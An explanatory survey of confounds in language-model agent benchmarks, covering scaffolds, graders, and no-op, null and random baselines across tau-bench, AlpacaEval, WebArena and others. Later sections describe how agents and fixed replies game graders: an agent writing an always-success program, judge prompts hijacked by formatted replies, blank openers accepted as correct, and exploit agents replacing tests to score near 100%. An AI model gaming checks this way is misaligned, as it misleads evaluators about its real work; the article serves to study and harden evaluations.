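# Confounds and No-Op Baselines in Evaluating Language Model Agents

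## What does an agent's score measure, and why compare it with a trivial baseline?

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over several steps. It reads a request, runs a program or a database query, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with an automatic check at the end. Most benchmarks summarize a run as one percentage, the share of tasks the agent passed, and leaderboards list that percentage next to the name of a model.

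An agent's score depends only partly on the model. It also depends on the scaffold (many papers call it the harness), which is ordinary code that prompts the model, runs its tool calls, handles errors and decides when to stop. The agent acts in a test environment, and a grader, which is either a program or another model, decides whether the attempt passed. A change to the scaffold, environment or grader can raise the score even if the model stays the same. One simple way to find out how much of a score comes from these other sources is to run and score a trivial baseline, such as an agent that does nothing, on the same tasks.

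### One task, from request to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service at an online shop and an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle. A second language model plays her, following written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent's prompt contains the shop's policy on matters such as returns, along with descriptions of the tools the agent can use to look up and change customers' orders.

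The scaffold adds the customer's message to the prompt and passes everything to the model, which outputs only text, either a reply to the customer or a request to call a tool. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it against the shop's database, appends the result to the conversation and prompts the model again. In a good run, the agent finds the order, settles the details with the customer and calls the tool that registers the return. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the end state that the benchmark's makers annotated in advance. The score is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A separate program, the evaluation harness, sets up a fresh database, starts the run and calls the grader.

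Evaluators swap the model to see whether the result changes, but other parts of the setup can change it too. Yao and colleagues tried several scaffolds. One uses the model's built-in function calling, another (ReAct) has the model write out its reasoning before each action, and a third (Act) has it write only actions. The tools and the prompt also matter. If a tool could register a return from the customer's name alone, the agent wouldn't have to search for the order, and if the prompt spelled out the procedure, it wouldn't need the policy document. A simulated customer who volunteers her order number is easier to serve than one who has forgotten it. The grader looks at the end state, and an agent that registers the right return without first asking the customer to confirm it leaves the same database as one that asks. The *τ-bench* paper acknowledges that a full reward may not be sufficient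 for success.

### What a leaderboard holds fixed

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write the score as $S(m, c, j)$, the reward that model $m$ receives when it runs under scaffold $c$ and grader $j$ marks the result. The scaffold includes the prompts. The notation has no separate variables for tools and environment, but it doesn't need them as long as they are the same for every model being compared.

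A leaderboard reports $S(m, c_0, j_0)$ for a list of models, using one scaffold, $c_0$, and one grader, $j_0$, but in effect presents the score as if it depended only on the model. Readers then take $S(m_1, c_0, j_0) > S(m_2, c_0, j_0)$ to mean that $m_1$ is the more capable model. That inference is safe if the order would hold under other sensible choices of $c$ and $j$, but readers can't check this from a leaderboard with a single column of scores.

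The ranking of models sometimes changes when the evaluation set-up changes. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks onto one shared scaffold and kept each benchmark's own success criteria. On the τ-bench shop tasks, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.0%. Under the shared scaffold, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 55.7% and GPT-4o fell to 28.7%. A rerun can differ from a published run in more than the scaffold, so we can't tell from these results which part of the set-up caused the reversal. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, offers a cleaner comparison because it ran ten models, in two set-ups each, through the same five scaffolds. The median gap between a model's scores on its best and worst scaffolds was 8.6 percentage points. The widest gap was for Qwen3.6-plus, which scored from 53.6% to 69.0%.

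The model still matters. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a regression that separates the effects of model and scaffold from the difficulty of each benchmark, and found that the spread between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as wide as the spread between scaffolds. That ratio depends on the pool, however, because a pool that includes both weak and strong models will have a wide spread. Disputes over leaderboards tend to concern models only a few points apart, where a swing of eight points can decide which one ranks higher.

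### Confounds and two kinds of validity

A confound is anything other than the model's capability that changes the score and that a reader could mistake for capability. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a team deletes a skill (a set of written instructions that the agent can load) to find out what it contributed, and the score drops. But deleting the skill also shortens the prompt, which can itself change the model's behaviour, so the team can't attribute the whole drop to losing the instructions.

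Some confounds sit in the benchmark itself. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy result. Task validity holds when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability that the task targets. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task. Together they make a chain:

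$$\text{capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{pass}$$

Task validity fails in τ-bench's airline tasks, where some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks without knowing any fare rules. Outcome validity fails in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from software projects, when a patch passes the tests without fixing the bug. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven.

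The "only if" is equally important, because the same faults can also lower scores. Princeton HAL keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page. In some of the discarded tasks, the answer key requires cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

### Baselines as controls

The baselines in the table work like the control group in a drug trial, which gets everything except the drug. Each goes through the same tasks and the same grader as the real agent, but lacks some ability or ingredient that the real agent has. Its score is the floor for comparison. If a no-op agent passes 30% of a benchmark, a real agent's 33% is weak evidence of ability. The reference solution is the exception, since it tests the top of the scale.

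| Comparison run | What runs | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No-op agent | An agent that takes no action, or ends at once with an empty reply | Tasks start out solved, or the grader accepts missing work |
| Null model | A system that returns the same fixed output whatever the task | The grader rewards a format or a stock answer |
| Random agent | A program that picks valid actions at random | Chance is enough to pass |
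| Scripted policy | Fixed rules that act in the environment, with no language model | A few rules are enough, and the language model adds little |
| Placebo control | Irrelevant text where a prompt, skill or memory would go | Any added text would have moved the score |
| Random-sample baseline | Independent samples from the model on the same budget, with the best or most common one kept | The gain came from extra attempts, whatever the method |
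| Reference solution | A known correct solution | Failures come from a broken task, or from a grader that rejects good work |

It is useful to run both a no-op agent and the reference solution, and doing so takes almost no effort. *Anchor* (2026) describes both checks for its benchmark of 300 business tasks in the Odoo management software. When the grader runs in each newly started environment with no agent, all 300 tasks get zero. When a script writes the known best plan into the same environment, all 300 get full reward. Users of Harbor, the software that runs the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark, are told to run the reference solutions to check that their machine is ready.

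*CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance work, reports that a no-op policy scores 0.00 on all forty tasks. This confirms that no task can be solved by doing nothing. The paper takes it as confirmation that no task can be solved by accident, but testing that would require an agent that acts at random.

The null model can reveal a different fault. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that asked an agent to reproduce a program that compares software version numbers. The program supplied was broken and reported success for every input, and the grader scored the copy on whether its output matched the broken program's. The agent noticed, wrote a replacement that always reports success, and got full reward. Running a null model that always reports success would have exposed the flaw before any agent attempted the task.

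Zhang and colleagues audited their own earlier benchmark, in which agents fetch trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models, Claude and Kimi, both averaged 97.5, while a rule-based script with no language model averaged 96.8. The scaffold handled retries, duplicate removal and submission, so the models had little opportunity to affect the score.

Placebo controls and random-sample baselines test what a developer has added to a model while keeping the model itself the same. In *VibeMemBench* (2026), coding agents normally receive notes from earlier tasks. The placebo control replaces these notes with a passage about sunny weather, a cat on a sofa and a woman who likes to cook dumplings. All three models scored lower with the passage than with no memory, by 0.7 to 3.4 points, but these differences are within the range of chance. The passage and the real notes differed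 in length, so length remains a possible confound. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate systems that breed and select programs over many generations with a random-sample baseline, a loop that repeatedly asks the model for a program from scratch. The loop has none of the tens of extra tunable settings in those systems.

An empty patch is worth trying as a baseline because it takes seconds, and a grader that accepts it can be ruled out without further study. *MLOps-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning engineering, leaves out empty patches on the grounds that real agents do not fail that way. It instead uses plausible but faulty solutions, such as one that handles normal inputs but breaks on malformed ones, and requires the tests to reject them. These solutions better show how well a grader detects faulty work, since a grader that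 rejects an empty patch may still accept a half-finished one.

### Earlier uses: random play and missing inputs

Comparing agents with trivial baselines is older than language model agents. When researchers began testing learning programs on Atari 2600 games, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) compared the programs with three players that do not learn. Random picks an action at random on every frame. Const holds a single action for the whole game, and Perturb holds one action 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Learning programs beat these players in 40 of 55 games. In a few others, among them Tennis and Double Dunk, taking no action scored best because it avoided losing points. In Asterix, holding the best single action throughout the game earned 650 points, while a human beginner averaged 620.

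Random play then became the zero of the scale. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) gives the formula that became usual for Atari results:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In Crazy Climber, random play scores about 10,780 points and a professional human player about 35,830, according to reference values from 2015 that *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses. A program with 10,780 points looks 30% as good as the human, but the formula gives it zero because it subtracts the random score. *Agentick* (2026) scales its agents' scores the same way, with a random agent at 0 and a strong scripted policy at 1.

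Another kind of baseline, from language research, is a model that sees only part of the input. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier was right 69.0% of the time on SNLI, the largest of their ten datasets, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced such results to the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. For instance, when they needed a hypothesis that the premise left open, they often just added a purpose to what the premise described.

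*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) tested agents that follow written directions through photographs of real houses, with and without vision. In unfamiliar houses, the blind agent reached its goal 22.1% of the time and the complete agent 19.6%. Under a different training method, the complete agent led by 21.8% to 13.9%, so which agent did better depended on the training method. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) found much the same for agents that explore a building to answer a question about it. Models that saw only the question did about as well as the complete agents, or better. *Shifting the Baseline* concludes that beating random play proves little if a system without the ability under test can do it too, so the useful comparison is with the best system that lacks that ability. This conclusion also applies to language model agents.

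### Claims about a model and claims about a system

Suppose a scaffold retries every tool call that fails. A company choosing a customer-service product wants the score to reflect those retries, because the customer gets her refund whether the model or the scaffold handles the failure. A researcher comparing how well two models cope with failing tools wants to exclude the retries as a confound, because they come from the scaffold. Both see the same leaderboard score, which includes the effect of the retries.

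Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe three ways people interpret an agent's score: as a property of the model when papers compare models, of the benchmark when people track progress in the field, and of the agent when someone decides what to deploy. They argue that only the last interpretation is currently well defined. To compare models, they accept either using the same fixed scaffold for every model or testing several models with each of several scaffolds and reporting how much of the variation in scores is due to the models and how much to the scaffolds.

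Locking the scaffold takes fewer resources, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) does this in a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, so that differences are "attributable to model capability". That claim is slightly too strong, because a locked scaffold yields a ranking under that scaffold. If the scaffold's format for tool calls happens to suit one model, the ranking will partly reflect that fit. *OfficePrism* claims less, since it reports each score for a combination of model, scaffold and set-up and doesn't attribute it to the model alone.

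*The Double Measurement Confound* uses an audit to determine what claim a score can support. A score supports a claim about the model only if the grader separates good work from bad, the scaffold leaves the relevant decisions to the model, and the run is repeatable. If the grader is sound but the scaffold is uncontrolled, the score supports a claim about the model and scaffold together. The audit places τ-bench in this category. A bad grader weakens both kinds of claim. Retries, a search tool and a careful prompt can all ship with the product, so customers can benefit from them too. But an empty reply that passes doesn't help customers, and the pass gives no evidence of the model's ability.

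## How can an agent that does nothing pass a task?

On some tasks the right outcome is that nothing changes, and a grader that checks only the outcome will pass an agent that did nothing. τ-bench has many such tasks. Yao and colleagues define the reward for each task as a product of two factors, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is the database comparison described in the previous section. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the text on a list of required outputs. In Mei Davis's task, the expected database differs from the starting one only by the return of the water bottle. The required outputs are 54.04 and 41.64, the amounts she could save with each of her two options. A no-op agent fails both checks.

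Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see the fare type and refuse. The grader tests whether $D_T = D^*$, where $D_T$ is the database at the end and $D^*$ is the expected one. A correct refusal leaves the starting database $D_0$ unchanged, so $D^* = D_0$. A no-op agent also changes nothing, so $D_T = D_0$ and the test passes. The task has no required outputs, so the second factor in the reward is also 1, and the no-op agent gets full reward without refusing the request.

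A no-op agent can pass a task that requires only a refusal, but not one that also requires an action. In another airline task, a customer wants to move a basic-economy flight to a different city, which the policy forbids. Because she booked it less than 24 hours ago, the agent may cancel it instead, and she accepts. A no-op agent fails this task because it leaves the booking in place.

### How often doing nothing is enough

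Zhu and colleagues found that a no-op agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6.0% of the shop tasks (7 of 115). The GPT-4o agent in the original paper passed about 61% of the shop tasks but only about 35% of the airline tasks, a lower rate than the no-op agent's.

GPT-4o could score lower than an agent that does nothing because an agent that acts can make forbidden changes. The tools enforce only some of the airline's rules, so an agent that gives in to a persistent customer can push through a change the rules forbid, and the database then no longer matches the expected state. A no-op agent can't make that error on a refusal task. *SABER* (2025) measured the effect of such errors in τ-bench runs of three models, separating actions that change data from those that only read it. Each additional deviation in the number of data-changing actions cut the odds of passing by 55–92%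 on the airline tasks and by 87–96% on the shop tasks.

Repeated attempts don't expose the no-op agent either. Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that all of $k$ attempts at a task pass, as a measure of reliability. If an agent passes $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks drops from about 61% when it has to succeed once to about 25% when it has to succeed on all eight attempts. A no-op agent does the same thing every time, so it passes either all $n$ attempts at a task ($c = n$) or none ($c = 0$), and the estimate for that task is 1 or 0 for any $k$. Its overall score therefore stays at 38% as $k$ grows, while a less consistent agent's score falls.

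The way the benchmark's makers tested their tasks helps explain why they missed this problem. They ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent more than 40 times on each shop task and reviewed the tasks with zero or low success rates. That is a good way to find ambiguous instructions and wrong answer keys, but it doesn't catch tasks that are too easy to pass. Few other developers were looking for such tasks. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, came with results for anything like a trivial agent, which in its case was a search engine.

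Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%. That figure is right for the no-op agent but too high for an agent that reads the policy and refuses for the right reason, because that agent's passes are legitimate. For a real agent, the overestimate can be anywhere from 0 to 38 percentage points, and it can't be determined from the total score alone.

### Replies that contain everything, and replies that contain nothing

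The list of required outputs gives less protection than it seems to, because the grader only checks whether each one appears somewhere in the agent's messages. On some tasks the required output is as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues wrote a second trivial agent that sends the customer the entire database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, one more airline task and four more shop tasks than the agent that does nothing. Requiring longer strings wouldn't stop this agent if the strings are copied from the database. Requiring a number that the agent has to calculate gives better protection, since that number may not appear in the database.

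WebArena, which tests agents on simulated websites such as shops and forums, includes some questions that have no answer on the site. The answer key for these questions reads "N/A", but the language model that judges the replies also accepts an empty one. A no-op agent passes about 4.4% of the benchmark. WebArena's text matching also ignores anything extra in a reply, so an agent that lists many candidate answers can pass if one of them is right. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the matching and the judge together inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

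That effect is small compared with the one in the airline tasks, and the mechanism differs slightly. In τ-bench, the no-op agent leaves the database in the correct state, so a stricter comparison of databases could not fix the problem. In WebArena, the agent should have reported that no answer exists, but the judge treats an empty reply as if it said so. A stricter judge would fix this by rejecting the empty reply.

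### What later versions changed

The current version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark is τ³-Bench, released on 18 March 2026 according to Barres, the lead author of its predecessor, τ²-bench. It corrects the airline, shop and telecom tasks by replacing wrong expected actions, removing ambiguities and tightening the pass criteria. Many of the corrections came from an outside audit at Amazon, and some came from Anthropic. The release announcement doesn't include a score for a no-op agent, so it's unclear how much of the 38% remains.

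Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a port of the benchmark to a public collection of ready-to-run evaluations, lists the scoring rules for each domain. In the airline domain, the agent must now make the right tool calls and also meet one or more goals written in plain language, which a grading model checks. How well these goals screen out a no-op agent depends on their wording. Such an agent would fail a goal like "the agent explains that the ticket is non-refundable", but it would meet one like "the agent does not cancel the flight", which doing nothing satisfies.

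The shop domain has no such goals. A task there may require certain tool calls and certain information, and if it requires neither, the grader has nothing left to check. For most tasks in the newer banking domain, the grader still compares the final database with an expected one.

Telecom tasks avoid the problem because of how they start. The *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an independent guide to the code, describes a generator that introduces small faults into a simulated service, writes a sequence of repairs and tests it in a fresh environment. If the starting state is faulty and the grader requires a repaired one, an agent that does nothing can't pass.

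Princeton HAL's cleaned airline set does not exclude tasks just because a no-op agent can pass them. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists answer keys that contradict the policy, wrong expected values, ambiguous descriptions and requests about dates in the past as reasons for dropping tasks. A refusal task with a correct answer key would stay in, so the cleaned set needs its own no-op run before anyone can interpret a score on it.

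### Correcting a score for its floor

Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, a no-op agent passes 19 of them, and a real agent passes 30. The real agent's score is 60%. Two quite different agents could have earned it:

| | Passed, of the 19 that a no-op agent passes | Passed, of the other 31 | Total | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 19 | 11 | 30 | 35% |
| Agent B | 12 | 18 | 30 | 58% |

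Agent A leaves the database alone whenever it should but completes only about a third of the tasks that require work. Agent B completes well over half of those tasks, but seven times it made changes when it should have made none.

The formula for Atari scores can correct for this floor too, with the reference solution in place of the human player. With $s$ for the agent's score, $b$ for the floor and $r$ for the reference score, the corrected score is

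$$\frac{s-b}{r-b}$$

Here $s = 0.60$, $b = 0.38$ and $r = 1$, which gives $0.22/0.62$, or 35%. This is correct for agent A but much too low for agent B.

To see why, let $a$ be the share of the floor's tasks that the agent passes and $q$ the share of the remaining tasks, which is what we want to know. The score is a weighted average of the two, $s = ba + (1-b)q$. Putting this into the formula with $r = 1$ gives

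$$\frac{s-b}{1-b} = q - \frac{b(1-a)}{1-b}$$

The corrected score equals $q$ only if $a = 1$, meaning the agent passes every task that a no-op agent passes. For agent B, $a$ is 12/19 and the second term is 23 percentage points, which is the whole difference between 58% and 35%. An agent could also score 60% by failing all 19 of the tasks that a no-op agent passes and passing 30 of the other 31. A total of 60% is therefore compatible with any $q$ from 35% to 97%, and only the per-task results can narrow that range.

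The formula suits multiple-choice tests better. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a four-option question guesses it correctly a quarter of the time, so subtracting 25% removes the credit they get by guessing. On a refusal task, an agent that doesn't know the policy and tries to please the customer may score zero, so subtracting the full floor takes away credit it never had.

For GPT-4o's airline score, the formula gives $(0.35 - 0.38)/0.62$, or about −5%. The result is negative because GPT-4o scored below a no-op agent, so it must have failed some of the tasks that a no-op agent passes. On the shop tasks, where the floor is 6%, the correction lowers GPT-4o's score only slightly, from 61% to about 59%.

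*Agentick*, a benchmark of grid-world games, applies the formula separately to each combination of task and difficulty level and averages the results. This works because its scores are graded returns and its reference programs generally do much better than random play. On a pass-or-fail benchmark with a no-op floor, the same procedure would give $0/0$ on each of the 19 tasks, because the floor and the reference solution both score 1. Leaving those tasks out of the average gives the correct 35% and 58%, but it also discards the evidence that agent B made changes it shouldn't have, so it is better to report pass rates for the two groups of tasks side by side.

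### Floors in recent benchmarks

An agent that does nothing scores zero on *Anchor*'s business tasks, partly because of how the benchmark chooses them. A solver searched for the best possible plan for each proposed task, and the pipeline discarded 732 proposals because they were impossible or the solver ran out of time. Every remaining task therefore has orders for the agent to fulfil. This keeps the no-op score at zero, but it also prevents the benchmark from testing whether an agent recognises an impossible request.

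The tasks use Harbor's format, which keeps the instruction, environment, solution and grader in separate files, so the no-op and reference checks are easy to automate. Neither check needs a language model, so a developer can repeat both after every change to a task.

*Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) keeps impossible tasks, yet scripts that read nothing still score low on it. Its 321 tasks cover Indian payments, tax, travel, form-filling and customer support, and 17 of the 55 travel tasks have no valid plan. Bathla's rule is that scripts that read nothing should solve at most 25% of the tasks in each set. One such script submits an empty answer, another always refuses, and a third always gives the most common answer. On the 50 tasks about UPI, India's instant payment system, they solve 0, 0 and 2 tasks respectively. On customer support, the third script solves 13% of the 76 tasks.

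On the public tax set, a script that reads all the documents but has two built-in errors solves 80% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solves 42 of the 50, or 84%. If the script's score counts as zero and a perfect score as 100%, Haiku scores 20%. That doesn't mean Haiku has only a fifth of the ability the tasks require, because the script already gets most of the work right. The set mostly fails to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one, which is a different problem from passing an agent that reads nothing.

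A random agent can score fairly high even where a no-op agent would get little. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts agents through ten psychology experiments in a web browser and scores each session from 0 to 100. Its random agent presses a valid key on every trial and averages 31.31. Finishing the experiment normally counts for 15% of the score, accuracy for 35%, and showing response patterns typical of human participants for 50%. Two of the experiments have no accuracy score, so finishing counts for more there. The random agent always finishes, which by these weights earns it about 17 of its 31 points. Another 10 or so come from the human patterns, partly because the scoring gives half credit for an effect that is in the right direction but not statistically significant.

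Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the four models in the main comparison, averaged 26.4, which is below the random floor. It often stopped early, so this average does not show that its choices were worse than random. In the 41 of its 100 sessions that contained enough data to measure the response patterns, it averaged 48.3.

In the foraging experiment, by contrast, the models did choose badly. Participants repeatedly decide whether to keep harvesting a patch or travel to a new one. The random agent scored 32.6, while all four models scored between 24.9 and 30.2 because they almost never left a patch and so matched the best decision less often than random key presses did.

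Fernandez and colleagues also used the random agent to repair the benchmark. In an early run, it passed several of the tests for human patterns too easily, so they tightened, replaced or dropped those tests before the final version. The random agent still scores 31, which inflates raw scores. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four, averaged 58.6, and random key presses earn more than half of that. The formula needs a reference score to convert this into a percentage of what is achievable, but no human participants have yet completed these versions of the experiments.

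### Giving credit for a correct refusal

Refusal tasks are worth keeping because they test whether a customer-service agent grants forbidden requests, which can cost an airline a lot of money. The correct outcome on these tasks is an unchanged database. But an unchanged database is weak evidence that the agent refused, and even weaker evidence that it refused for the right reason, so the grader has to check more than the database.

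One way to keep an agent from passing by doing nothing is to require a reason for each refusal. In *Navital Gym*, an agent that finds a request impossible must say so and give the right reason to pass. In the customer support tasks, the agent submits its decision and a reason code, and the grader compares both with an independent calculation. Bathla designed this so that an agent can't pass by declining without reading the order. Some tasks also require the agent to act when it refuses. In six of the payment tasks, a fake merchant requests money, and the agent should decline the request and report it.

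The grader could also check whether the agent looked up the relevant facts. Seven of the 13 tools in τ-bench's airline domain don't write to the database, and one of them retrieves the details of a booking. A grader with access to the log of tool calls could require the agent to retrieve the right booking before refusing. But this rule can penalise a good agent that took a different route. If two tools both reveal the fare type, the grader should accept either. Yao and colleagues' grader deliberately lets the agent make any read-only calls, and requiring look-ups would remove some of that freedom.

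A script that retrieves every booking and then refuses every request could still pass a look-up rule without any understanding of the policy. Adding similar requests that the agent should grant, such as a refund on a refundable ticket, would expose the script because it would wrongly refuse them. The script is also a more demanding baseline than a no-op agent for any benchmark with a look-up rule.

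TauIndianBankBench, a set of 1,000 retail-banking tasks cited by Bathla, provides some evidence of how much these checks matter for real models. Its grader checks the final records and also whether the assistant took every required step and made only changes the customer requested. For each model tested, between 6.5% and 12.0% of sessions pass on the final records alone even though the assistant skipped a step or made an unrequested change. This is well below the 38% floor in τ-bench's airline tasks. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks have different tasks, but it fits the idea that capable agents usually do the work even on tasks they could have passed without it. A gap of 6.5 to 12 points could still change the ranking of models with close scores.

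## Can an empty or constant answer satisfy the grader?

In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that does nothing often ends with the correct result. A null model, which always gives the same output, can pass even when that output is plainly wrong if the grader misses the error. The best-known demonstration of this involves language models used as graders, usually called judges.

### A fixed reply that beat leading models

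AlpacaEval 2.0 tests chat models on 805 instructions. For each one, a judge sees the instruction and picks the better of two replies, one from the tested model and one from a reference model. The headline figure is the tested model's win rate, adjusted for judges' tendency to favour long replies. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, entered null models in AlpacaEval 2.0 and two similar benchmarks, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge in all three.

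GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave win rates below 1% to replies that simply praise themselves, such as one asserting that it is accurate, relevant and complete. A fixed reply laid out like the judge's own prompt scored higher. The evaluation software builds that prompt by pasting the instruction and both replies into a template, and GPT-4 treated part of the pasted reply as the template, so it judged a made-up comparison instead of the real one. An automated search raised the scores further by trying small changes to the start of the reply and keeping those that the judge favoured.

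| Benchmark | Fixed reply, written by hand | Fixed reply, after the search | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search used instructions from a public dataset, so keeping the benchmarks' own questions secret would not have prevented this. Adjusting for length raised the final reply's win rate on AlpacaEval from 76.9% to 86.5%, because the reply is short.

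### Blank replies and newer judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges accept responses with no content even when they are given the correct answer and only have to decide whether the response matches it. They noticed this while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), typically openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept marking them correct.

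They then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. GPT-4o did worst on grade-school arithmetic, where it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer 53.6% of the time. OpenAI's o1 accepted the same sentence on 37.3% of those questions. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the high-school mathematics problems in MATH, but on almost none of the questions in a mixed-subject set. Averaged over all ten responses and five sets, the rates were much lower, at 14.6% for GPT-4o, 6.0% for o1 and 12.4% for Claude. Because the rates vary so much between sets, it makes sense to test a judge on the benchmark it will grade.

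Checking a judge against human graders may not reveal that it accepts empty responses. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but it accepted the ten empty responses 66.8% of the time. The ordinary answers were a model's attempts to solve the problems, so agreement on them is weak evidence of how the judge handles empty responses.

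*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes the fault to judges solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the response. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the arithmetic problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was also unreliable. It lowered the overall average for Qwen2.5-72B but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Retraining worked best: after they added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to the training data, the resulting judges accepted each of the ten responses at most 5.4% of the time on every set.

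These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, so we can't use the rates to determine what a current judge would accept. Deliberate attacks remain a problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tested several defences, such as filters that look for instructions hidden in a reply. Each defence let a significant share of attacks through, and combining them helped but didn't stop every attack.

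Evaluators can easily test whether an empty submission passes. *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on biological image analysis, scores a mock submission that contains only a report describing a complete analysis, with no output files. The submission's outcome score is zero on every task, and the judge finds no evidence for any of the steps the report describes.

### Audits of agent benchmarks

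Many agent benchmarks grade with ordinary programs that run tests or compare files. Persuasive wording doesn't affect these programs, but they may rely on a file that the agent could have written. In April 2026, a team at UC Berkeley reported an audit of eight influential agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the team's exploit agent scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of them without solving a single task. It scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

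The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May and describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, searches the code for eight classes of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it through the official evaluation. The agent may not alter the benchmark beforehand, and the exploit may use only what a model could see and do in a normal run. On nine of ten benchmarks, the exploits passed nearly every task, including all 369 in OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed the 300 database tasks and none of the other 603.

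BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, which fall into these classes:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | A benchmark with this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Missing isolation | The tests run in an environment that the agent's work can change | SWE-bench Verified |
| Answers within reach | The agent can open a file or web page that contains the answers | NetArena |
| Running the agent's text as code | The grader executes part of the answer it is supposed to check | AgentBench |
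| Instructions to the judge | The judge's prompt doesn't separate the agent's answer from the grading instructions | WebArena |
| Weak text matching | A reply passes if the right answer appears anywhere in it | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some path through the grader avoids a failing mark without checking the content | MLE-bench |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader reads a result that the agent could have written itself | FrontierSWE |
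| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | AgentBench |

The total of 219 flaws isn't a good measure of how vulnerable the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or a whole benchmark. One benchmark-wide flaw can be enough for a perfect score, while dozens of single-task flaws barely change the score. Running the exploits confirmed only the flaws they used. The only evidence for the rest is a coding agent's reading of the code, and according to the paper, some of the flaws may not be exploitable.

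The paper's checklist for benchmark makers includes running a no-op agent on every task and treats any score above zero as a gap in the scoring logic. That rule needs an exception for tasks where doing nothing is correct. The check also misses most of the faults in the table. A no-op agent writes no files or code, so a score of zero doesn't show whether the grader would accept a forged result.

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found a fault of this kind in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. The agent can access the password-protected archive that holds the tests. The password prevents it from reading the tests but not from replacing them, so an agent can score 100% without doing any of the tasks.

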